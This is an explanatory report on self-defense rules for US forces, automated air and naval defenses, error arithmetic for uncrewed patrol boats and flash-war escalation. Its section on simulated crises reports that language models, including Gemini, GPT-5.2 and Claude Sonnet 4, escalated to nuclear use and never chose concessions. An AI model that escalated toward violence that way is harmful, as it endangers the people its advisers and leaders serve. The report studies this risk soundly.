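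The war was already under way in May, when the U.S. military applied the term self-defense to strikes on ports and launch sites, the kind of counterattack that can usually wait for a decision higher up. By July 7 it was using a different term. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Complete New Round of Retaliatory Strikes Against Iran* (2026) described "offensive strikes" on more than 80 targets in response to attacks on merchant ships.

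### Defending someone else's fighters

The United States extended the doctrine further in Syria, where it worked with the Syrian Democratic Forces, an alliance of militias fighting the Islamic State. In June 2017 a US Navy fighter shot down a Syrian government jet that had dropped bombs near these militias. The American-led coalition justified this as collective self-defense of its partners. No American unit had come under attack, and Congress had not authorized force against the Syrian government.

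The 2005 instruction allows US forces to defend foreign forces, but only if the president or the secretary of defense authorizes it. Ingber warns that a commander could nevertheless decide on the spot to fight for a partner without input from the White House or the Pentagon's civilian leaders, because no public procedure shows how officials choose partners or who decides in the moment. Taken literally, that warning is hard to reconcile with the instruction. More likely, a senior civilian approves a partner once, perhaps months ahead, and local commanders then decide when that partner is under threat and therefore whom to fight.

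According to Ingber, the secretary must now notify Congress within 48 hours of making a partner force eligible for such protection. Lawmakers then learn that American forces may fire to defend a new group, but not whom they may fire on, since that may depend on who attacks the group. If the patrol's orders covered an ally's coast guard as well as the Navy, the boats could fire in a dispute that began between two other countries.

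Hathaway (2023), a specialist in international law at Yale, argues that loose domestic limits on the president have let the United States expand its claims of self-defense under the United Nations Charter, and that this has weakened both the authority of Congress and the Charter's general ban on force.

### Several legal powers under one name

Gary Corn, then an Army colonel and the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, argued in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* (2016) that the instruction merges powers that have different legal sources. A state's right to defend itself comes from international law on the resort to force. A soldier's power to shoot an attacker at a checkpoint should, in his view, come from the domestic and human rights law that governs any state official who uses force. And in war, soldiers may attack enemy forces even if those forces aren't threatening anyone,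 which isn't self-defense.

Corn traces the confusion to the Cold War, when the rules gave naval forces guidance on defending the nation. Later versions applied the same framework to every platoon and individual. As the American government took a broader view of when a state may strike first, that view also applied to individual soldiers. The phrase "inherent right", which comes from the UN Charter, also led many in the military to conclude that they had a natural right of self-preservation that no superior could restrict. Corn replies that soldiers on a mission act for the state, which decides how much force they may use.

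The confusion can also make soldiers too cautious. In the Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), two military lawyers worry that American troops have learned to look for a hostile act or hostile intent even in war, when the law may let them attack without either. In their example, self-defense would not justify shooting a fighter who has just left a firefight, but the laws of war might.

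Lawyers disagree about where unit self-defense comes from. Trumbull (2012), in *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force*, argues that it is a separate right under customary international law, the unwritten law formed by what states do and accept as binding. Yoram Dinstein, a scholar of the law of war, holds that a single unit returning fire is exercising the nation's self-defense on a small scale. The disagreement matters in practice because states must report acts of national self-defense to the UN Security Council.

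At sea, defending a unit is nearly the same as defending the nation. Corn concedes that an attack on a Navy ship can reasonably be considered an attack on the nation, unlike an attack by bandits on a platoon guarding food aid. A captain who fires back is therefore both protecting the crew and using force for one state against another. Corn's criticism of the rules' legal basis is weaker for the patrol, which is at sea, but the political stakes there are much higher than at most checkpoints.

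### Why no commander can wait for permission

The case for unit self-defense is that an attack may leave no time to ask for permission. The crew of the Stark had perhaps two minutes once the first missile was in the air, and no president could have given permission in that time. Requiring captains to ask first would mostly get sailors killed, and an enemy who knew about the requirement could exploit the delay. Trumbull points out that militaries around the world recognize the right. Ingber herself accepts that presidents cannot take part in every decision their government makes.

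This argument is a convincing answer to anyone who wants a vote, or even a phone call, before a ship defends itself. But it covers only the shot that stops an attack, not a later counterattack or the decision to send the ship there. It also weakens as commanders read "imminent" more loosely, because if a threat need not be immediate, there may well be time to ask for approval.

Trumbull gives an example of the limits of unit self-defense. Troops on a mission in a friendly country learn that the leaders of earlier attacks on them are meeting in a warehouse. Destroying the building might be wise, and the chance might soon pass, but it would probably not be unit self-defense, because nothing suggests that these people are about to attack again.

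Officials must therefore control crewed ships mostly through where they send them and what they allow after the first exchange of fire. With uncrewed boats, they could also order a retreat when the boats are threatened, without putting a crew at risk. In Corn's view, the power to fire belongs to the state, so the secretary could withhold it from the boats entirely, whether or not an uncrewed vessel has a right to defend itself.

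## How does a machine apply a self-defense rule, and how often is it wrong?

A captain can judge hostile intent from everything known at the time, but a computer can use only its sensor readings and the information people have entered. Existing air and missile defenses therefore apply a self-defense rule as a series of tests. These tests work best against missiles, because few innocent objects resemble them. The patrol in the strait has a harder task because many innocent boats behave much like hostile ones.

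### From radar echo to gunfire

The military calls the steps that end in an attack a "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain, as Work (2021), the former deputy secretary of defense, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. In a typical defense, the steps run roughly as follows:

1. **Sensing.** A radar picks up echoes, and software links those from successive sweeps into a "track", a single object with a position, speed and heading. Interference can produce a track where nothing is moving.
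2. **Classification.** The software compares the track with stored descriptions of missiles, aircraft or ships. It may also send a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Silence can mean an enemy, a civilian or a broken transponder.
3. **Threat test.** The software projects the track forward to see how close the object will come, and when.
4. **Weapon assignment.** It chooses a gun or launcher that can reach the object in time.
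5. **Firing.** A Patriot battery, which fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles, calculates an intercept point before launch. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, it can correct the missile's course by radio until the missile's own radar tracks the target.
6. **Stopping.** The system checks whether the object is still a threat, then fires again or ceases. A person may also order it to stop, though perhaps too late for a missile already in the air.

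Small differences in the measurements can decide whether a craft counts as a threat. Suppose one of the patrol's boats is lying still and treats any craft that will pass within 200 meters as a threat. A craft three kilometers away meets that test if its course is within about four degrees of straight toward the boat. A helmsman steering around waves could move in and out of that range several times a minute.

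In automatic mode, the Navy's Phalanx gun runs the whole firing sequence by itself. Its radar follows both the target and the gun's own bullets, and the computer corrects the aim until the target is gone. Newer versions can also fire at small boats, but they have a camera that lets an operator look at the boat first.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, covers a much larger area. Its crew can enter rules in advance that combine features such as speed, altitude and direction. In automatic mode, the system engages tracks that match those rules unless someone stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent decades working on Patriot, describes that system's two modes in a 2017 essay for CNAS, a Washington think tank. In semi-automatic mode the crew approves engagements, and in automatic mode the battery fires unless the crew intervenes. Work notes that both Aegis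 and Patriot can quickly return to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

Dickinson, in *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors*, points out that people operating such defenses often have little time to accept or veto the machine's choice. Militaries have tried to compensate by using these defenses in simple surroundings, such as at sea or in remote areas, and mostly against objects rather than people. The patrol is also at sea, but it is in a busy strait where the objects have people aboard.

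### Turning a purpose into numbers

Hostile intent is hard to code because identifying it requires a judgment about what someone else means to do, which no sensor can measure. Engineers instead use measurable behavior that tends to accompany an attack. They might let an uncrewed boat fire at any craft within 1,000 meters that is moving faster than 15 meters per second, heading almost straight at the boat, and ignoring a radio warning. An attacker might do all of this, but so might a smuggler running from the coast guard or a fisherman with a broken radio who hasn't noticed the low, dark boat.

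The test can also miss hostile craft. In October 2000, two men brought a small boat slowly alongside the destroyer USS Cole in the port of Aden and set off a bomb that killed 17 sailors. A rule loose enough to catch a slow, friendly-looking approach would also catch many harmless boats in the harbor. Without better evidence, engineers can miss fewer attackers only by hitting more bystanders.

Radar emissions are better evidence than speed. Ships and missile batteries use fire-control radar to aim weapons, so pointing one at an aircraft looks like preparation for a shot, but it doesn't prove that a shot is coming. In 2018 Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of aiming such a radar at a Japanese patrol plane. South Korea denied it, and nobody fired.

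Software trained on recorded encounters might detect subtler patterns, such as how fishing boats move when they are hauling nets. But its training data would include thousands of innocent approaches and very few real attacks, and the next attacker may behave differently from the last. A rival who worked out the limits could also send a harmless craft across them to provoke a shot. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego similarly warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents that make the United States lose access to bases abroad.

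Missile defenses mostly avoid having to judge intent, because an object flying at a ship at 1,000 meters per second is almost certainly a weapon. Designers have also limited the kinds of target a weapon can attack and the extent of its search. Work describes CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that listened for submarines and ignored surface ships, in a part of the ocean with no civilian targets. He also says the Pentagon tested but never fielded LOCAAS, a weapon that would have searched a large area for missile launchers by itself. Officials feared mistaken attacks, particularly as the search grew wider or longer. A patrol that watches a shipping lane for weeks searches a wide area for a long time, so it raises the same concern.

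### Ten wrong engagements out of fifteen

When attackers are rare, most engagements can be wrong even if the software is very accurate. Suppose the patrol tracks 10,000 craft, of which 5 are hostile. Its software correctly identifies 99 percent of the hostile craft and mistakes 0.1 percent of the innocent ones for hostile, and the boats hit everything classified as hostile. They will hit about 5 hostile craft and about 10 innocent ones (0.1 percent of 9,995). About two thirds of the craft they hit are therefore innocent, although the software classifies 99.9 percent of all craft correctly.

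All of these figures are invented, so it matters how the result changes with them.

| Case | Hostile craft in 10,000 | Hostile craft detected | Innocent craft misread | Hostile craft hit | Innocent craft hit | Innocent share of those hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 99% | 0.1% | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| Perfect detection | 5 | 100% | 0.1% | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| More misreading | 5 | 99% | 1% | 5 | 100 | 95% |
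| Less misreading | 5 | 99% | 0.01% | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| Only one attacker | 1 | 99% | 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| Half the craft hostile | 5,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 4,950 | 5 | 0.1% |

Mistaking fewer innocent craft for attackers helps a great deal, while detecting more attackers hardly helps because the software already catches nearly all of them. The last row is closer to a naval battle, where few of the same software's shots would be mistakes. A weapon that performed very well in war could therefore be dangerous in peacetime, even with the same code.

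If the boats track 500 craft a day, they will have tracked 9,000 after eighteen days. At the starting error rate, they should have hit about nine innocent craft by then, and the chance of hitting none is roughly one in 8,000. Eighteen days without a mistake would therefore be good evidence that the software's error rate is lower than that. But if the software misread one innocent craft in 3,000, it would still have a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes in that time, and at that rate about 40 percent of the craft it hit would be innocent.

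The rarity of attackers also makes it hard to test the software before deployment. Suppose 5 of every 10,000 craft are attackers, and no more than one in ten of the craft hit may be innocent. The software may then misidentify no more than about one innocent craft in 18,000 as an attacker. To show that with 95 percent confidence, testers would need some 55,000 encounters with innocent craft without an error. They could run that many in simulation, but the simulated fishermen would behave only in ways the programmers had thought of.

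The calculation assumes that errors occur at random, but real errors rarely do. If the software misidentifies one local type of ferry, it may make the same mistake every time one passes.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq are the best-documented errors of this kind. In March and April, batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes a third case, in which a battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response.

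The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the battery's computer misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew thought it was coming straight at them. They queried it, got no answer because the Tornado's identification equipment wasn't working, and fired in what they took to be self-defense. A British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad because they covered types from around the world instead of the threat Iraq posed. The battery was also cut off from its headquarters and could not see the wider air traffic.

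In the Navy jet case, the system reported a ballistic missile. According to published accounts, the crew readied the launchers while the battery was in automatic mode, and the battery fired without a separate order.

Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot engagements in the war, two of which brought down allied aircraft. That is 18 percent, though 11 is a small sample. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the invasion, so the batteries shot down about one allied aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The error rate was much lower per flight than per engagement because there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

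Iraqi aircraft stayed on the ground. The physicist Theodore Postol told the Los Angeles Times, for *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, that there was therefore never a reason to fire at an airplane. A commander could have forbidden the batteries to engage aircraft, but that would not have prevented these two shootdowns, because the system showed both aircraft as missiles.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot batteries had too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a greater part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. It also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as "puzzled" that the identification problem never attracted enough support for a proper fix. An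 earlier Army briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), said that exercises had already shown that too small a share of aircraft was being positively identified, and recommended operating the batteries manually.

Putting a person back in charge would not have been enough. The Army Research Laboratory's review began with a general's concern about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. *Machine Failing* (2024) looks further back, to the years when contractors wrote Patriot's software with too little contact with the soldiers who would use it. These explanations are compatible, since bad software put the wrong symbol on the screen and crews had neither the training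 nor the information to doubt it.

The crews also had good reason to favor firing. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) estimate that missing an incoming missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the numbers are 1,000 and 10, firing saves lives on average once the chance that the track is a missile passes about 1 percent. Counting only deaths, an uncrewed boat protecting only itself would not be justified in firing at any probability, because holding fire would kill no one.

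People misidentify targets as well. Work cites an analysis of Afghanistan which found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces, and that human operators made most of those mistakes. He thinks better automation might have prevented the Vincennes disaster by relieving an overloaded crew. *Machine Failing* instead treats the Vincennes as another case in which decisions about software added to the danger. Both could be right, since software can help a crew with one task and mislead it on another. But Work's case for AI concerns recognizing objects, and it gives little reason to expect a machine to guess a stranger's intentions better than a captain would.

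### May an empty boat defend itself?

Even if the software is right that the approaching craft is trying to destroy the boat, it isn't obvious that the boat may fire. Lin (2016), a scholar of cyber policy at Stanford, raised this problem for aircraft in *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*. Under the standing rules, an American pilot caught in the beam of an anti-aircraft battery's fire-control radar may have the right to destroy the radar. Lin asked whether the operator of an armed drone would have the same authority when the beam falls on the drone. He said only that the answer surely depends on the circumstances.

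The textual case for allowing force to defend an uncrewed vehicle is fairly strong, because the rules' public definitions don't require a person to be aboard each vehicle that a commander defends. A drone may also be protecting people. If it is the only thing watching for missiles near a destroyer, shooting it down may be the first step of an attack on the ship. Rivals could exploit a machine that never fires back.

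However, the right to fire without asking anyone exists mainly to protect people, and the operator of an uncrewed drone can withdraw the drone or accept its loss. Destroying the radar would probably kill the people operating it. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he had been told might kill 150 people, saying it would not have been proportionate. His decision was about retaliation rather than protecting a drone still in the air, but it suggests that a president may value a machine very differently from a crew.

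Commanders could turn the circumstances Lin mentions into orders. They might let an uncrewed vessel fire at an incoming missile or drone, but at a crewed craft only to protect people. This would mean losing some uncrewed vessels, but it would leave the hardest judgment, whether strangers in a small craft deserve to be shot at, to a person who can be questioned afterwards.

Lin's drone has an operator who would make the decision, but on the patrol nobody would make it. The duty of self-defense falls on unit commanders, and a boat is not a commander, so in law the boat could only be carrying out the judgment of the person who activated it.

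### Defenses that skip senior review

The Pentagon partly assumes an answer to Lin's question in its directive on autonomous weapons, which exempts several categories of weapon from the usual approval by three senior officials. The two relevant categories cover only operator-supervised systems that engage "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people as such.

The older exemption covers the defense of staffed installations and crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, but only local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot in their automatic modes are the familiar examples. The newer exemption, which the Pentagon added in 2023, covers the defense of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels and does not include those limits. On the text alone, a weapon defending an uncrewed vessel can therefore qualify more easily than one defending a crewed ship.

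The patrol might well fit the exemption. Its boats are deployed uncrewed vessels, and a small craft is presumably materiel even though hitting it may kill the people inside. The boats are operator-supervised if an officer ashore can watch and stop them. The definition depends on what designers built the system to allow, so a broken radio link on one night may not change the category. But the exemption would not cover any mode the boats have for continuing to fight without supervision. It also may not cover firing to protect a mission, for example at a crew trying to tow away a sensor.

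An exempt weapon still has to go through testing and a legal review, and its users must follow the rules of engagement. The Pentagon's acquisition guidance must require officials to document why the weapon qualifies, and regional commanders need specific approval to use it for non-exempt purposes. A reasonable argument for the exemption is that militaries have decades of experience with close-in defenses, so three of the department's busiest officials need not examine each new gun that shoots down missiles. However, that experience comes mostly from shooting at missiles and aircraft, and it is of little help in judging the intentions of a small boat's crew.

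It is hard to know how the system works in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about which weapons have gone through the review, and in early 2023 Breaking Defense could not establish that any had. The deputy secretary of defense may also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticized the department for keeping that power. Meanwhile, armed boats with no crew are getting closer to use. Tan mentions Project Whiplash, a reported effort to build armed autonomous jet skis.

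The U.S. Congress has addressed the waivers in *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the fiscal 2026 defense act. But a boat in an exempt category needs no waiver, so Congress would not learn from waiver notices that the boat exists.

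## Could two automated defenses escalate before anyone intervenes?

If one of the patrol's boats fires at a harmless craft and officers on the far shore take an hour to find out what happened, the damage may end there. But if the far shore also has an automated defense, it may fire back within seconds, and the patrol's other nine boats then have a real attack to respond to. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash wars" among the risks that writers on AI and deterrence have raised. No known war has started this way, so the evidence comes from arithmetic, financial markets, wargames and a few incidents in which people still made the decisions.

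### Why an exchange grows or dies out

Suppose each side answers the other's last move with one whose size is a fixed multiple of it. If the multiples are a and b, each full round multiplies the size of the moves by a × b, so after n rounds a first move of size x has become x × (a × b)ⁿ. The exchange grows if a × b is more than one and dies out if it is less than one. If a and b are both 0.9, their product is 0.81, and after ten rounds the moves are about an eighth of their original size.

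In 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs drove up each other's prices without either seller intending it. The biologist Michael Eisen described the incident in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which the AI Incident Database reprints. Used copies of the out-of-print biology book started at $35.54, but the two new copies each cost more than $1.7 million. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. Some hours later, the other program raised its own price to 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round therefore raised prices by about 27 percent, which compounds to about 116-fold over 20 rounds. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 before somebody noticed. If it started near $135, the price it later returned to, the climb took about 51 rounds, or seven weeks.

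Neither program malfunctioned. Eisen guessed that the first seller wanted to slightly undercut the competition, and that the second didn't own the book and would have had to buy the first seller's copy to fill an order. Each rule made sense if the competitor wasn't using a similar program.

The first seller undercut its competitor every day, and its price still rose rapidly. A government could likewise order its forces always to respond with slightly less force than they received and still end up in a growing exchange, because the other side escalates by more than enough to make up the difference. The first seller could have stopped the spiral alone only by setting its price below about 79 percent of the other's.

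Military rules can easily produce factors above one. Because the American standing rules let a response exceed the provocation and let units defend each other, one shot at one boat could draw fire from all ten. Two sides that intend only to match each attack can also escalate if their sensors overstate the attacks. If each side perceives every attack as 20 percent larger than it was, the product of their factors is 1.44 and the exchange grows 38-fold in ten rounds.

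A defense that only shoots down incoming missiles doesn't fit this model, because destroying a missile gives the other side nothing new to respond to. Two ships with such defenses could face each other for years without escalating. The multiplication begins when a defense also fires at whoever launched the attack, or at craft with people in them, as the patrol's boats do.

### When a round takes seconds

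The booksellers had weeks to notice their mistake because each round took a day. The table keeps their growth rate and changes only the length of a round. It uses five minutes as a rough guess at how long a senior commander would need to learn of the shooting and order a stop.

| Length of a round | Time for 116-fold growth | Growth in the first five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 days | None |
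| 1 hour | 20 hours | None |
| 1 minute | 20 minutes | About 3-fold |
| 15 seconds | 5 minutes | About 116-fold |

If each round of escalation takes an hour, the commander can act before the other side first responds, but if each round takes 15 seconds, the commander's order arrives after 20 rounds. Each side follows the same rules in both cases, so a policy that was safe with human crews may be unsafe once software carries it out faster.

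Real weapons would not follow this curve for long, because a small boat carries few missiles and their flight time sets a minimum length for each round. The patrol would probably run out of ammunition or boats within minutes. But by then the two countries might have sunk several of each other's vessels, and larger forces nearby could have joined in under their own self-defense rules. CNAS (2021) warns that if combat moves faster than humans can control, leaders could lose control of escalation and find it much harder to end a war.

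### How a five-second pause stopped a crash

The stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010 is the usual example of fast programs driving each other to a result nobody wanted. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of the American regulators' report. That afternoon, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it finished in about 20 minutes. The company had made an earlier sale of that kind partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

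High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them with one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, which the selling program treated as a sign of plentiful buyers, so it sold faster even though buyers were disappearing. The contract's price fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes.

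At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilized and then rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes. The selling program kept running until about 2:51, so the recovery began while the original cause was still active. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its claim. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concludes that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it, and recommends more use of short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening.

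Pauses that firms chose separately had a worse effect. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far. When these systems stopped at about the same time, some stocks had so few buyers left that their shares sold for a penny. After the market closed, the exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60 percent away from earlier prices.

### What could serve as a trading halt between enemies?

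The exchange could halt trading for everyone because all trades in the contract went through its computers. No one has that power over two rival navies. The market also had investors who wanted to buy once prices looked too low, whereas a pause in a fight lets both sides reload. Officials can cancel trades after the market closes, but they cannot reverse the sinking of a ship.

A pause could still help after an accidental shot, when neither government wants a war. The two governments could agree in advance that their uncrewed vessels will pull back after any exchange of fire and stay back while officers talk on a prearranged line. Each side would worry that the other might shoot first and then invoke the agreement, but it would worry less if the agreement still allowed it to intercept incoming missiles.

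Existing agreements are poorly suited to uncrewed systems. According to Breaking Defense, Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, found that some agreements require precautions an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as posting lookouts around the clock, while others cover only crewed vessels and aircraft. CNAS (2024) sets out possible confidence-building measures (agreed practices that reduce the risk of accidents and misunderstandings) for American and Chinese uncrewed systems. It suggests that the United States could benefit from adopting the measures' principles even if China does not.

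Acting alone can work, because if one side's factor falls to zero, the product is zero whatever the other side does. The Navy could program each boat to fire once in response to an attack, then retreat and only intercept missiles until an officer renews its authority to fire back. The Navy would lose a few boats this way. If the other side kept shooting, it would no longer be answering American fire, and officers could reasonably conclude that it meant to attack.

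Such a halt should take effect by default, so that it works even when jamming blocks an order to stop. Designers would also have to apply the limit to the whole patrol, because ten boats that each fire once can still destroy ten craft.

### Why autonomy could weaken restraint in cyberspace

Ammunition and flight time do little to slow an exchange between computers, so the simple model should fit cyber operations better than naval ones. Yet states have seldom escalated after cyberattacks, which means the model's factor has usually been well below one. Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, summarizes an explanation from Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan. A government that wants to retaliate may not have the tools or the knowledge of weaknesses in the attacker's systems that it needs at the time. Leaders also sometimes hesitate to respond at all.

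Deeks gives four reasons why highly autonomous systems may weaken these restraints:

- **Preparation.** Autonomous systems may get into an adversary's networks more quickly, with less advance work by people. The Pentagon was already pursuing part of this ability in 2017, when it contracted for Voltron, a project to find, repair and exploit software flaws automatically.
- **Signaling.** Governments can avoid unintended escalation by making their intentions clear. That is harder if an operation starts without human planning, perhaps against an opponent whose identity nobody has established.
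- **Unpredictability.** Autonomous programs may behave in unexpected ways, especially when they meet other autonomous programs. A United Nations research report that Deeks quotes compares this to stock market flash crashes and warns that even simple systems may interact unexpectedly before a person can step in.
- **Provocation.** A third state could deliberately set off an exchange between two of its adversaries, even if both had tried to prevent one.

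Preparation would remove the practical obstacle that Borghard and Lonergan identified. Automation would also remove the other restraint, since a program that counterattacks by itself doesn't hesitate as a worried minister might. Provocation by a third state may be the hardest danger to test for. Both defenses could work as designed and still do what that state wanted, and each government's records would show that the other had attacked it.

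If an attacker uses computers in a neutral country, an automatic counterattack can also hit that country by mistake and draw it into the conflict. If the country has an automatic defense of its own, that defense may strike back.

Deeks calls it "far from clear" that governments would release such systems without plans to keep meaningful control over them, and notes that Robert Work envisioned human oversight and automated safeties. Her four reasons explain how the good record so far could mislead, but they don't establish that escalation is likely.

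### A wargame about thinking machines

In 2020 the American research organization RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory study that included a wargame in which both sides had AI and autonomous systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, particularly signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

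This was one game, played before militaries had much experience with such systems, so its outcome depended heavily on what its designers and players assumed the machines would do. It can show how events could unfold, but not how often they would unfold that way.

The human players' behavior is more informative. They used different autonomy settings to show resolve. A side that switches to automatic fire signals that backing down is its opponent's only safe choice, since nobody will be there to change course. A 2025 survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz likewise found that automation may make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control. Leaders may therefore be most tempted to remove the pause for a human decision during a crisis, when they most need it.

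### Language models in simulated crises

More recent studies put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the role of national leaders or their advisers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against each other or copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides made a forecast, announced an intention and then secretly chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

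At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When a model became less aggressive, it only reduced its level of violence.

The simulation also included random accidents, in which the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, an accident turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign, which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, in the other. An accident does more damage when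 both sides are already near the top of the escalation ladder.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation level was 175 (nuclear posturing) in open-ended games and 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack) in games with a time limit. But the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

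Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", with fictional states and conditions for victory. The games had no human players for comparison, but Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

A less competitive test produced less alarming answers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for single recommendations, with no opponent. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of responses. Most of these were threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, at 1.9 percent, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 percent. The two studies used different models and options, which may explain some of the gap between them. Repeated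 play against an opponent, with victory as the goal, may also produce escalation that single questions don't reveal.

The models' answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of prompts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put models in a game between two fictional countries and changed only the language of the prompt. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

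*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) argues that the alarm is premature. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of an earlier study in which one model played eight simulated nations, which interacted for 14 days and tended to escalate. Nearly eliminating the randomness in the model's answers cut its average escalation score by 48 percent. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions.

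These small changes greatly reduced escalation, though they did not eliminate it. The study used one small model and ten runs per setting, and it did not measure whether the simulated nations still achieved their goals. If adding fewer than fifty words can halve a model's aggression, someone who writes the instructions carelessly may increase it without knowing.

None of these studies tests a weapon. They simulate a president's decisions, such as whether to surrender or start a nuclear campaign, while the patrol's software compares speed, distance and heading with fixed limits. The simulations therefore can't be used to estimate how often the boats would fire. They are better evidence about software that advises leaders after the first shots, when a tired official may accept a recommendation that would have been different on another run.

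### When the loss is only a machine

Some of the best evidence against a flash war comes from cases in which a country lost an uncrewed aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which security professionals responded to the shootdown of an American aircraft, which had a crew in some games and was a drone in others. Teams that lost a drone retaliated less severely. Lin-Greenberg argues in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) that this is because losing a machine puts less pressure on leaders to take revenge.

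Iran's shooting down of an American surveillance drone in June 2019 supports this. The drone, a large Global Hawk, was flying near the Strait of Hormuz, and the two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump called off retaliatory strikes shortly before they were due because of the expected deaths, and said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard the drone. An Iranian commander said his forces had held fire on a crewed American plane flying nearby. The United States still responded, reportedly with a cyberattack on Iranian military computers, but nobody died.

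The 2019 case suggests that uncrewed patrols could make some crises safer, because a rival can destroy a boat without killing anyone. But leaders who expect a mild response may take greater risks with drones or be quicker to shoot at them. A bigger problem is that the restraint in 2019 came from people who had time to think. Trump had most of a day between the shootdown and the planned strike. An automated counterattack would have hit the missile battery before anyone told him how many people might die.

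Governments may recognize the risk of escalation and keep automatic weapons out of such situations. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, expects senior American policymakers to limit fully autonomous weapons during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan for this reason. If they do, the risk of a flash war will come mostly from defenses that nobody had time to switch off or that nobody thought of as offensive.

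In the strait, though, the first craft lost may have people aboard. Leaders on the far shore would then be responding to the deaths of their own citizens, so neither the Global Hawk case nor Lin-Greenberg's games gives much reason to expect them to hold back.

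## What happened when nuclear and cyber authority was handed down in advance?

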